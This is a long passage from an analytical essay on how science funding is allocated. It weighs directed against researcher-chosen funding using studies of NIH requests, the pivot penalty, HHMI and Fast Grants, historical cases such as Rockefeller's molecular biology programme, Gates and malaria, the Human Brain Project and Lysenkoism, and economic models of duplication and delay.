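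Suppose every scientist receives a base of $100,000 and must give half of her total funding to other scientists. A scientist who receives another $200,000 from colleagues has $300,000, so she gives away $150,000 and spends the rest on her own research. Someone whom nobody supports must still give away half of her $100,000, so everyone can count on $50,000. Raising the required share moves the system away from near-equal funding and concentrates money on the scientists whom others favour.

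Bollen and colleagues simulated the scheme with 37 million papers and 770 million citations, assuming that scientists would give money to the people they cite. When scientists passed on about half of their funding, the spread of budgets resembled that of actual NSF and NIH grants. They describe individual budgets as highly similar too, but the correlation between simulated and actual funding was only 0.27 for the 65,610 scientists they could match by name. Some names may have been mismatched, which would lower the correlation. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the scheme can reproduce the decisions of review panels at less expense. Citations are also a rough guide to where scientists would send money.

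The scheme uses knowledge that review panels lack, since scientists hear which colleagues are careful and which have run out of ideas. It also shares some weaknesses of peer review. Donors mostly know work close to their own, so a newcomer with a strange idea would probably have only the $50,000. *Using democracy to award research funding*, which considers voting as an alternative, notes that the most esteemed researchers would also have the most to give away. If they agree on what is promising, the money will go to that work. Regranting and the S-process, which some funders of AI alignment research use, also divide decisions among several people, but the funder chooses those people.

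Friends could agree to fund each other, so Bollen and colleagues would keep donations confidential and analyse the records for signs of collusion. They suggest that the rules might also bar gifts to advisers, former students, close collaborators and people at the same institution. These are often the people whose abilities a scientist knows best, so barring such gifts to prevent favouritism would also exclude much of the private information the scheme could have used.

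## What does it cost to move researchers off the problems they chose?

In the 60-person example, a researcher can switch from method A to method B and immediately be as good at it as anyone else. Real researchers who switch have to learn new techniques, buy equipment and persuade reviewers who have never heard of them. Economists have estimated the cost of such moves from grant applications, citations and comparisons of scientists on different kinds of funding.

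### Paying scientists to change topic

The most direct estimate comes from US medical research. NIH scientists can propose any project within the agency's broad mission, but the agency also issues requests for applications, its version of the RFP. Each request sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children or treatments for opioid abuse. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study.

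He paired each of about 140,000 scientists with each request, which gave just over 20 million pairs, and looked at who applied. To measure how far a request was from a scientist's earlier papers, he used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the database of medical literature. It scores two texts as similar when both repeatedly use the same rare terms. He could then compare how much more often scientists applied when a topic was closer to their work with how much more often they applied when the request offered more money. If a topic one step further away deters as many applicants as an extra million dollars attracts, that step costs a million dollars.

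How close a request was to a scientist's existing work affected the decision to apply much more than the money on offer. The average chance that a scientist applied to any one request was about 5 in 10,000. In one version of Myers's estimate, a request one standard deviation closer to the scientist's work raised that chance by about 17 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1 per cent of scientists to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

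Myers concluded that getting a scientist to make a small move, of one standard deviation, takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, that is the difference between a similar trial of a dengue vaccine, which would be a close next project, and a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, which would be an average one. An early draft put the cost of such a move at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in *The elasticity of science* (2018), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. For a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work, Myers (2019) estimated about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

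The NIH attracts applicants to the topics it requests with awards only about 8 per cent larger than open awards in the same research area and year. This is enough because a request draws the few people who already work close to the topic, and they need little persuading. Moving a typical scientist, who works further away, would take much larger sums. Myers had to infer those sums because the NIH has never offered them.

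His estimate may also reflect scientists' doubts about a topic as well as the trouble of changing direction. NIH staff told him that they write requests partly to fill gaps, meaning areas where the agency has no active grants, and some gaps exist because the scientists who know the subject think it is unpromising. A funder who paid people to overcome that reluctance would be overriding the private information it most needed. Congress also presses the agency to cover particular diseases, but Myers thought this might steer requests toward promising topics, because patient groups tend to lobby for diseases where the scientific opportunities are good.

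Myers tested whether requests change what scientists do or just fund work that would have happened anyway. The study compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the requested topic. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the money redirected research only for about as long as a grant lasts.

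The requested work was at least as good as other work. Applicants to requests and to open competitions had similar records beforehand, with about 17 papers each as first or last author. Afterwards, the applicants to requests averaged 10.3 such papers and the others 9.0. In 2018 Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. In the published version, he thought the productivity of the scientists who respond might more than offset the extra cost. The applications in this comparison date from around 2004, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison.

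A funder could hire more researchers instead of redirecting existing ones. In the 60-person example, 14 people would have to move from A to B to reach the planner's division, which would cost $14 million a year at an extra $1 million each. Hiring ten more credit-seekers would raise the field's chance of success by the same amount. At about $400,000 each, roughly the average first-year cost of an NIH grant, they would cost $4 million a year. The comparison is rough because it assumes that ten trained people are available and counts the whole $14 million as a cost, although the scientists would spend it on research.

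### The pivot penalty

Scientists may ask for so much money to change subject because the move is likely to hurt their careers. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021) measures how far a paper departs from its author's previous work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author cited before. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2025, covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents granted between 1985 and 2015.

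The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had, a pattern that Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty. About 7 per cent of the papers that stayed closest to their author's earlier work were among the 5 per cent most cited, compared with about 2 per cent of those that went furthest. Patents followed the same pattern. Papers that moved a long way were also harder to publish.

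Researchers who change subject may differ from those who don't. Some move because their old line of work has failed, and their next papers might have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled many scientists to new subjects at once, including the rush into COVID-19 research in 2020. According to Nature Asia, COVID papers generally had a high impact because everybody wanted the information, but the impact was markedly lower for authors whose earlier work was further from the subject. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) reports that even extreme interest in the subject did not cancel the loss of citations.

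In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, thought the paper said too little about the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that journals' changing preferences or the timing of rewards might explain part of the pivot penalty. If a new line of work takes ten years to show its value, a count of citations to its first papers will miss most of that value.

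Citations also measure credit, and a newcomer's paper may get few of them because readers in the field don't know the author. The penalty is therefore a good estimate of what researchers lose by moving, which helps explain why they demand so much to change topic. It is a poorer estimate of how much less their work on the new topic is worth to the field.

The field's loss reduces what a planner can gain. Suppose the 60 researchers have already split 52 to 8 between problems A and B, and anyone who now moves from A to B is less productive there than the eight who started on B. A planner who knows this would move fewer people, and each move would help less.

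| Movers' productivity on B, compared with those already there | People the planner moves | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0 | 0.747 |
| 30 per cent | 2 | 0.747 |
| 50 per cent | 9 | 0.758 |
| 75 per cent | 12 | 0.777 |
| 100 per cent | 14 | 0.795 |

If movers are half as productive, planning adds about one percentage point instead of five. If they are 30 per cent as productive, roughly the ratio between the hit rates for the longest and shortest moves, it adds almost nothing. The table's figures are for movers who never catch up. People who learn the new method in three years and stay for twenty would justify many more moves, so the fading that Myers found is a serious problem. A funder that pays for one grant may cover the years of learning and then lose the researcher just as the new skills become useful.

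Myers observed that almost no major funder pays laboratories to change their focus, and he knew of no grant made solely for that purpose. Funders expect results from their money. A grant that covered a year of retraining and some equipment might cost less than a large award for research on a particular topic. It would need to cover equipment because a scientist cannot start without it, and single pieces routinely cost more than $100,000.

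Established researchers can also make it easier or harder for others to enter a field. Myers cites research showing that when a field's leading scientist died unexpectedly, people from neighbouring fields moved in. Perhaps the competition had deterred them, or the leader's influence over what the field accepted. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of American doctoral admissions, finds a similar barrier for people who do not yet have a reputation to lose. Applicants who want to change discipline do worse in admissions, though a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage.

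In the same study, students who had changed discipline were less likely than others to graduate and no more likely to produce outstanding work. Admissions committees may therefore be partly right to hesitate over such applicants, and a funder who wants to bring newcomers into a field will probably do better if it also pays someone there to train them.

### Freedom as a treatment

Unlike a request for applications, funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) lets scientists choose their projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with scientists on NIH grants. It studied 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 and, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), followed them through 2006.

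To separate the effect of the Institute's support from its choice of people, Azoulay and colleagues compared its appointees with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each person's record to estimate the chance that the Institute would have appointed them, and gave more weight to the comparison scientists whose records most resembled those of the appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment, so that a constant difference in talent between the groups would cancel out.

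Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators published about 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published about 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues took these poorly cited papers as evidence of risk-taking, because scientists whose work was simply improving should have had fewer of them.

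The rise in failures is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it appears. Output rose by 39 per cent and failures by 35 per cent, so the share of papers that failed hardly changed, while the share that became great successes rose by about two fifths. That is a good result for the Institute, but people who had started to take bigger risks would probably have had more failures per paper. The changes in the investigators' subjects are stronger evidence of exploration, because they suggest that the investigators were following new lines of inquiry.

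The weighting can only correct for what a scientist's record shows. An interview committee may notice that a candidate has an excellent unpublished idea, which would make the Institute's money look more effective than it is. Appointment also brings more money, and prestige that attracts citations and good students. Nintil, a blog that has reviewed this evidence, puts the Institute's support at about $1 million a year, compared with about $700,000 a year for five years from a similar NIH scheme, the Director's Pioneer award. The study is therefore evidence for the whole package when given to exceptional people, and doesn't show how much of the effect comes from freedom.

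A longer grant may not be enough to make researchers take more risks. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics in a national survey hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. A researcher who needs a permanent job in four years still has to publish before then, however long the grant lasts. Longer and larger grants did make researchers less concerned with speed, and Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is for resources.

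### What scientists say they would do with free money

In April 2020 Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, a private fund for urgent COVID-19 research. The founders expected a few hundred applications because only people already working on the disease could apply, according to RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021). They received 4,000 within a week, and by the end of the year they had made more than 260 grants.

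The founders of Fast Grants later surveyed its recipients. Of the 81 who answered a question about unrestricted funding, 78 per cent said their research programme would change "a lot" if they had it. In another answer, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant. The founders concluded that the present system treats scientists as the best people to fund but does not trust them to decide what work makes most sense.

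The 78 per cent is hard to interpret. Fewer than a third of the recipients answered, and those with the strongest complaints about ordinary funding may have been the most eager to reply. Respondents were also answering people who had just given them money and whose views on scientific bureaucracy were well known. "A lot" could mean a new subject, or the same subject with a bigger laboratory and bolder experiments. The change was also hypothetical, so respondents could say they would make it without having to abandon a half-finished project or tell a doctoral student that her thesis topic no longer fitted the laboratory.

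The answer about the grants has a similar problem, since recipients cannot know what would have happened without a grant. Some might have found other money a few months later. But the delays did happen. A Yale group that developed a successful saliva test for the virus could not get timely funding from its own school of public health, although the university's endowment exceeds $30 billion.

### Choice under ordinary grants

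The survey asked scientists about topics they would pick themselves, whereas Myers measured their willingness to work on a topic the NIH had picked. This difference could explain why the survey seems to contradict his finding that scientists would not move far even for large sums. A virologist might refuse a large grant to study opioid addiction but leave vaccine trials if somebody funded the work on ageing that she has wanted to do for years.

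A scientist's published papers may not show what she wants to work on, because she can publish only on work that someone has funded. Myers measured distance from those papers. If the last three panels preferred vaccines, her papers will be about vaccines, and a request for work on ageing will look like a long and expensive move, even if she already wants to study ageing. Much of the difficulty would then lie in equipment and reputation.

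Ordinary grants therefore steer researchers too. *Matching Researchers to Funding Calls* (2026) describes how funders set priorities that applicants must meet or adapt to. Fierce competition gives applicants more reason to adapt. Success rates for early-career researchers at the NIH recently fell from 26 to 19 per cent, and some European calls now fund fewer than one proposal in ten. A researcher facing those odds will tend to submit the project that a panel is most likely to approve, even when she believes more in another.

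Even open competitions with no listed topic have this effect. The NIH has a grant that supports a researcher's whole programme instead of a single project, but the Good Science Project counted only 6,053 such awards among 224,582 NIH projects from 2019 to 2021, less than 3 per cent.

The usual arrangement is therefore a poor example of free choice, and a funder who replaces it with a request for proposals may override fewer researchers' choices than it seems to. Some who respond will be giving up the agenda they judge best, while others will be returning to one that review panels kept them from pursuing. HHMI investigators changed subjects after their appointment, which suggests that the second group exists, although the extra money may also have made new work possible.

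A funder cannot easily use an RFP to distinguish scientists who already wanted to work on the topic from those who came for the money, because both submit enthusiastic proposals. It could ask applicants for evidence that they wanted to do the work before the call appeared, such as an old rejected proposal or a pilot experiment they paid for themselves. Whether they continue after the money runs out is weaker evidence. In Myers's data, the redirected work faded within about five years, which could mean that the scientists never believed in the requested topic or that they did but couldn't persuade the next panel to fund it.

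## What happened when one funder directed or dominated a field?

Myers's figures come from small, separate requests for applications, so they provide little evidence about what happens when one funder pays for much of a field, or controls all of it, for ten years or more. The evidence on that question is historical and comes from a few well-known cases.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and biology

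In the 1920s the Rockefeller Foundation and its sister boards gave large sums to science but avoided choosing the research. In *The Management of Science*, the historian Robert Kohler describes trustees who worried about seeming to dictate to scientists. One board granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, but only 1.6 per cent went directly to research. Nearly all the rest paid for buildings and endowments.

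Universities soon outgrew the Foundation's income, and its leaders decided they could keep their influence only by concentrating on fewer things. In 1932 Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist from the University of Wisconsin, took over the natural sciences division. He wanted biology to adopt the techniques and experimental standards of physics and chemistry. He also asked the trustees whether science might learn to "rationalize human behavior" and breed superior people. The Depression helped him, because many people blamed physical science for the slump, which made a programme on living things easier to defend.

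Weaver mainly used project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. They typically supported physicists or chemists who would work with biologists and bring a new technique to a biological problem. Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University used heavy water to study living things, and The Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution fast enough to separate large molecules. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects. At that rate they would have cost about $260,000 a year, as much as the earlier board had given directly to research in seven years. He looked for candidates himself and often discreetly influenced their plans. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff persuaded researchers to take up biological problems.

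Weaver chose fields much as Kitcher's planner would, by asking what more money would achieve there. He mostly left nutrition alone because government and drug companies already paid for it. But he wanted visible results, so he passed over fields that needed a critical mass. In 1938 he described biophysics as an orphan subject that able young physicists avoided because it offered few permanent jobs. It needed professorships, laboratories and training before it could produce much, and the Foundation was unwilling to pay for them.

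Scientists objected to the programme in 1934, when the trustees reviewed the Foundation's policies. Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory, asked for "Less plan" and more scientific opportunism. Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, argued that a plan would exclude some research and tempt scientists to do other research to get grants. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate biology, and suspected that the officers approved some projects because they fitted the scheme.

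Raymond Fosdick, the trustee in charge of the review, wrote that he had got "very little" from these reports. He paid more attention to David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, who supported the programme but doubted that it would solve any important problem quickly. Fosdick told the officers to choose projects more sceptically. To save money, the trustees also ended the grants that universities could spend as they liked and cut fellowships outside the favoured subjects. Weaver therefore had more control after the review, and scientists whose work did not fit his programme had less money to apply for.

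### How much of molecular biology did Weaver cause?

In 1938 Weaver named the work he was supporting "molecular biology". In *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, the Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, credits the Foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". The Foundation's grantees included Linus Pauling, who worked on chemical bonds, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who showed how genes govern chemical reactions in cells.

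Kohler argues, more narrowly, that Weaver changed the direction of several disciplines, above all biochemistry. Few of Weaver's grants in that area went to conventional biochemists, and the older leaders of the American discipline got almost none. By the late 1930s a new generation, many of them from the programme, could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. Weaver himself wrote in 1936 that much of his money had added to the quantity of research without changing its nature, though some work would not have happened otherwise.

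In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the stronger claim, that the Foundation had created molecular biology. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister 2011) describes her argument. She accepted that the Foundation had speeded up the use of molecular methods, but denied that it had therefore created molecular biology, which became a discipline only in the 1960s. She thought the Foundation's contribution to that later development was more apparent than real. Four other historians published replies.

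Part of this dispute is about what needs explaining. Grant records can show that Weaver paid physicists and chemists to work on proteins and genes in the 1930s, so Kohler's claim about techniques is well supported. The Foundation's influence on the discipline thirty years later is harder to establish, because so much happened in between. Its programme ended in 1951, by which time governments and industry were paying for much more of the research. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, gives the Foundation a vital early role but also describes how Nazi persecution drove many of the field's founders to Britain and America. The field's major discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s came from a loose network of groups in Cambridge, Paris and elsewhere. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* likewise argues that the field had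 many origins and was not a planned merger.

Weaver's idea was not new either. Kohler notes that geneticists, embryologists and chemists were already calling for a more physical and chemical biology. A funder who backs a movement that has already begun will later appear to have started it. Weaver probably brought the new instruments into biology sooner, but nothing in the record shows whether he did so by two years or fifteen.

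### The Gates Foundation and malaria

The Gates Foundation's *Strategy Overview* (2011) says that the foundation concentrates on problems that do great harm to poor people and receive too little funding, and that it pays for research where proven tools do not exist. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria.

By then the Gates Foundation was the largest new source of money for malaria research. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) puts its spending on malaria research since 2000 at about $1.2 billion, or roughly $150 million a year, compared with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s. The foundation dates from 2000, so the earlier figure presumably covers all funders. If so, the foundation alone was spending nearly twice as much per year as all funders combined had spent in the 1990s.

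The Gates Foundation gave very large grants on the advice of few people. The Scientist's *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* reported that three experts made the key recommendations on about $550 million a year for global health. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine received $40 million for malaria, which Eleanor Riley, who helped direct the project, said was twenty times what the school would normally call a large grant. The foundation's call to eradicate malaria also changed which research topics received attention. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*, the foundation heavily emphasized a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but would not keep the vaccinated person from catching it.

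In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, wrote in a memo to its director general, Margaret Chan, that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because each one's funding was linked to that of the others (*United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008). *The New York Times* obtained the memo the following February. According to its report, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, Kochi argued that scientists in such a group have an interest in protecting one another's work, so independent reviewers become hard to find. He also feared that the Gates Foundation would push for its favoured research to guide the WHO's recommendations. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that it did not second-guess scientists or "hold captive" those it backed, and that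 it encouraged external review.

Yamada's reply does not fully answer Kochi, because a foundation can ask for extensive outside review and still get reviewers who all depend on its money. If Kochi was right, the foundation had made it harder for itself to learn that its plan was failing, since the people best able to say so had a reason to keep quiet.

But Kochi was not neutral, and his memo also defended the WHO's authority over malaria policy. Center for Global Development's *Arata Kochi* (2006) had praised him for seeing that the divided malaria field needed more consensus, so he was not opposed to common plans. In March 2008 he argued that the money would do more good if it were spent on mosquito nets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). His charge about reviewers could be checked by counting how many qualified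 referees had no Gates money before and after 2000, but the press reports of his memo mention no such count.

The results are hard to attribute. In 2021 the WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, for wide use in children. The foundation had helped to pay for its trials, but scientists at the drug company GSK and the US Army had created it in the 1980s. Without the foundation, the vaccine would probably have arrived later, or perhaps not at all, because few companies expect to profit from a vaccine for poor children. The foundation appears to have contributed more by paying to finish an existing project than by choosing a research direction.

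### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission's Human Brain Project, directed by Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began in 2013 and built a large budget around one scientific design. Its central aim was to simulate the human brain, with tens of billions of neurons, on a computer. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) gives an expected cost of €1.19 billion over ten years and lists 113 partner organizations. About half of the money for the next phase was to go to the consortium's core project. The other half, largely from national funders, was for "partnering projects" attached to it, so the plan would also influence how governments spent their own research budgets.

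Many laboratories refused to join the Human Brain Project at the start because they thought its approach too narrow. In June 2014 the project's leaders submitted a plan for the next phase that removed a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories. A month later 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, which eventually drew more than 750 signatures. The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) criticized the project's narrow goals, its governance and its lack of openness. The signatories wanted a transparent review. Failing that, they wanted the Commission to move the money to grants for projects that individual scientists propose, and they pledged not to apply for partnering projects. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist in Portugal,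 called it a narrow computing project without a realistic plan for understanding the brain.

According to BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, Markram called the criticisms "premature" and compared them to the early backlash against the Human Genome Project. The comparison is weak because biologists knew roughly how long the genome was and could check each stretch of the sequence, but neuroscientists had no agreed test of whether a simulated brain was right.

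The Commission at first expressed confidence in the project. A mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt of Germany's Jülich research centre, then examined the dispute and supported many of the criticisms in his March 2015 report. The project dissolved the three-person executive committee that Markram had led and brought cognitive neuroscience back. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain, after spending about €600 million, roughly half the advertised sum. It left detailed maps of brain regions and EBRAINS, a shared collection of data and computing tools.

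The Commission can take credit for the tools, because no single laboratory would have built them. The project is harder to judge as a test of central direction, because after 2015 it no longer followed the plan the Commission had chosen, and nobody knows what neuroscientists would have found with €600 million in ordinary grants.

### Genetics in the Soviet Union

Soviet leaders wanted bigger harvests, and Lysenko promised them. Until 1948 his opponents could still teach genetics, do research and criticize him, even though one of them, Vavilov, had died in prison. In April of that year Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist who headed the science section of the Communist Party's Central Committee, accused Lysenko of trying to suppress other approaches. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign as president of the agricultural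 academy. Zhdanov had to back down and wrote a letter of repentance.

The academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Lysenko said that genetics was false, anti-Soviet and harmful to agriculture, and later announced that the Central Committee had approved his report (The Scientist, *Stamping Out Science, 1948*). Geneticists then had to confess their errors. Officials stopped genetic research, and it did not recover until the mid-1960s, after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported Lysenko, lost power. *Lysenkoism against Genetics* (Borinskaya et al., 2019) describes substantial losses in agriculture, genetics, evolutionary theory and molecular biology, and a break in what older scientists could pass on to younger ones.

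The damage is easier to attribute than any of the successes above, because one meeting stopped Soviet genetics research for reasons unrelated to its results. During the ban, biologists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA and deciphered the genetic code. The ban prevented Soviet geneticists from attempting this work, though they might not have made those discoveries anyway, because the Cold War also cut them off from foreign colleagues.

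### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Did other funders remain? | Could critics affect the plan? | Did it add work or displace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | Yes, including universities, which paid overheads | Partly: choices became more cautious, but the plan survived | Mostly added, though unrestricted grants ended |
| Gates Foundation | Yes, but with less money | Little visible effect | Mostly added, with a shift towards eradication |
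| Human Brain Project | Yes, national and European | Yes, after the threat of a boycott | Added tools, but at first cut cognitive neuroscience |
| Soviet genetics | No | No, and the state punished them | Displaced almost the whole field |

The presence of other funders seems to explain much of the difference in what critics could do. Neuroscientists could threaten a boycott because they had salaries and grants from elsewhere, and a project meant to unite European neuroscience lacked credibility without them. The malaria scientists in Kochi's memo had more to lose, and the complaint came from Kochi, a WHO official who did not depend on the foundation's research grants. Soviet geneticists had no employer other than the state. A second funder can be valuable even if small, because it supports some people who can criticize the main plan without losing their funding.

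Weaver displaced little existing research because he mostly brought outsiders into biology. The physics departments that lent him their staff were much larger than the new field, and the universities went on paying for the laboratories. The Human Brain Project caused more anger relative to its budget because its leaders were choosing which existing neuroscience to exclude. A funder that mistakenly opens a neglected area wastes only its own money and some researchers' time, whereas closing an active area also loses whatever its researchers would have found.

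A later Rockefeller programme came closer to overriding researchers' own choices. From 1984 to 2000 the Foundation paid for research on rice genetics and, according to its archive, had to convince some reluctant laboratories to take part. No DNA map of rice existed when the programme began, but researchers had one by 1988. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries eventually took part. The programme suggests that experts may neglect a topic they don't consider unpromising, because they work on something else and nobody has paid them to look. This account is the Foundation's own description of its success, and it omits which laboratories refused and what the others gave up.

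### The cases people remember

All these cases became famous because of how they ended. Suppose 100 funders each try to direct a field and ten of them transform it. If historians write about eight of those ten and five of the other 90, readers will see eight successes in 13 cases, and direction will appear to work 62 per cent of the time rather than 10. Opponents of planning make the opposite mistake. Because Lysenko is so memorable, they treat his case as typical of directed programmes, although hundreds of them produced ordinary results.

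The same selection happens inside a single programme. People remember Weaver for funding Pauling and Beadle. He also supported work on rays that dividing cells supposedly gave off, which other scientists could not confirm. In 1936 he listed Dorothy Wrinch among the researchers who best showed his programme's deeper influence, but her theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong. The trustees closed his earth sciences programme after a few small grants. García Deister, drawing on Abir-Am, writes that prizewinners and official spokesmen for molecular biology increasingly told its history as a story of origins and heroes, which favours the funders who supported those heroes.

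Even an accurate success rate for directed programmes would not show whether direction helped without a rate for undirected ones. Weaver's files list the 39 projects he had chosen by the end of 1934. If they also record the proposals he turned down, a historian could compare what became of each group, which would be part of a fairer test.

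## Does a deadline favour direction?

Weaver's programme in biology lasted almost twenty years, long enough for him to drop disappointing projects and start others. People who want to direct research often argue that their problem cannot wait that long, so somebody has to take charge. Economists have studied this argument since the 1950s, and their results suggest that a deadline can justify deciding centrally which teams do the work but is a poor reason for telling those teams how to do it.

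### Waiting and duplication

Suppose two laboratories could each run an expensive clinical trial. Either would run it alone, but neither wants to pay for it and then find that the other has run the same trial. Each may wait to see what the other does, or both may start. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, studied this problem using two companies that are considering entering a market with room for only one.

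In Bolton and Farrell's model, each company knows its own cost but not its rival's, and the two cannot talk. In every period a company either enters or waits, and the game ends as soon as anyone enters. Companies with low costs give up more profit by waiting, so they enter sooner, and independent choice tends to give the work to the lower-cost company. A planner who knows neither company's cost can only pick one at random, but can do so immediately. Bolton and Farrell conclude that independent choice is better when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information, and worse when the problem is urgent and private information matters less.

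In a small example, solving the problem is worth 1 to society, and each team's cost is 0.25 with probability 0.3 and 0.75 otherwise. A team that enters alone earns 0.9, while two teams that enter together earn 0.2 each, which does not cover even the lower cost. If a planner picks a team without knowing its cost, the cost averages 0.60, so society gains 0.40 on average.

If the teams decide for themselves, a cheap team enters at once because it expects a profit of 0.44. An expensive team would lose 0.06 on average by entering at once, so it waits. If nobody enters in the first period, each team can infer that the other is expensive too. According to *Bolton Farrell (1990)* (2010), a set of notes on the model, each team then enters with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between entering and waiting. Here that probability is (0.9 − 0.75)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.21 per period.

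In 9 per cent of cases both teams have low costs and both enter, so society gains only 0.5 because it pays for the work twice. In 42 per cent only one team has low costs, and it does the work alone for a gain of 0.75. In the remaining 49 per cent both have high costs, and it takes 2.6 periods on average before either starts. Even then, both start together 12 per cent of the time.

The value of this hesitant process depends on the discount factor δ, which is the share of its value that a result keeps if it arrives one period later. Adding up the three cases, independent teams achieve

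W = 0.36 + 0.03δ/(1 − 0.617δ)

The table compares this with the planner who picks a team immediately. The last column adds a planner who spends one period learning each team's costs and then picks the one with the lower costs.

| Discount factor | Independent teams | Planner who picks at once | Planner who learns the costs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (delay is free) | 0.438 | 0.400 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.421 | 0.400 | 0.455 |
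| 0.8 | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| 0.5 (each period halves the value) | 0.382 | 0.400 | 0.253 |

The blind planner does better than the independent teams when δ falls below about 0.73, as Bolton and Farrell's conclusion about urgency suggests. If a cheap team's cost is 0.5 instead of 0.25, private information matters less because choosing the right team saves less, and the blind planner does better by 0.325 to 0.288 even when delay carries no penalty. With these numbers, a lack of urgency is not enough to make independence the better choice, because the teams still sometimes duplicate each other's work.

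A funder who raises the prize to get a quicker start should expect more duplication. If a sole entrant earns 0.8 instead of 0.9, two expensive teams start together only 4 per cent of the time, but they wait an average of 6.3 periods.

Urgency has the opposite effect on the planner who investigates first, who does best when there is plenty of time and worst when there is little. An expensive team would also have a reason to tell the planner it is cheap, since it makes a profit of 0.15 if it gets the job. A planner who takes one period to decide and learns nothing from the delay does worse than the independent teams at every discount factor. Many real funders are in roughly this position, because they have to draft a call, wait for proposals and convene a panel. An urgent problem favours direction only if the person in charge can act sooner than the researchers would.

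Research differs from this model in ways that mostly favour independent teams. Researchers can ask each other who plans to run the trial. A second team is pure waste in the model because any team that starts is certain to succeed, but real teams can fail, so a second one may be useful. Bolton and Farrell find that the coordination problems disappear as the number of companies grows large, provided that everyone knows how costs are distributed. Their argument for direction is therefore strongest for work that only two or three groups could do, such as a trial that needs a rare facility.

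### What a planner can learn in time

A deadline also limits what researchers can tell a planner. *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2008) models a principal who needs an input from each of two agents, where the best amount of one input depends on the amount of the other. Each agent privately knows the cost of producing their own input. Reading and writing messages takes time, and production has to begin by a fixed date, so they can exchange only a limited number of messages. Each agent therefore still knows more about their own costs than anyone else does when production begins.

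Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove that under these conditions the principal should always let the agents choose how much to produce after they have exchanged messages. The agents can use everything they know when they choose, whereas a principal setting production targets can use only what they had time to report. Self-interested agents might abuse this freedom, so the principal keeps control of the contracts and bases each agent's pay on the messages and on what both agents produce, so that the choices that benefit the agents also suit her. She would gain nothing by letting one agent write the other's contract.

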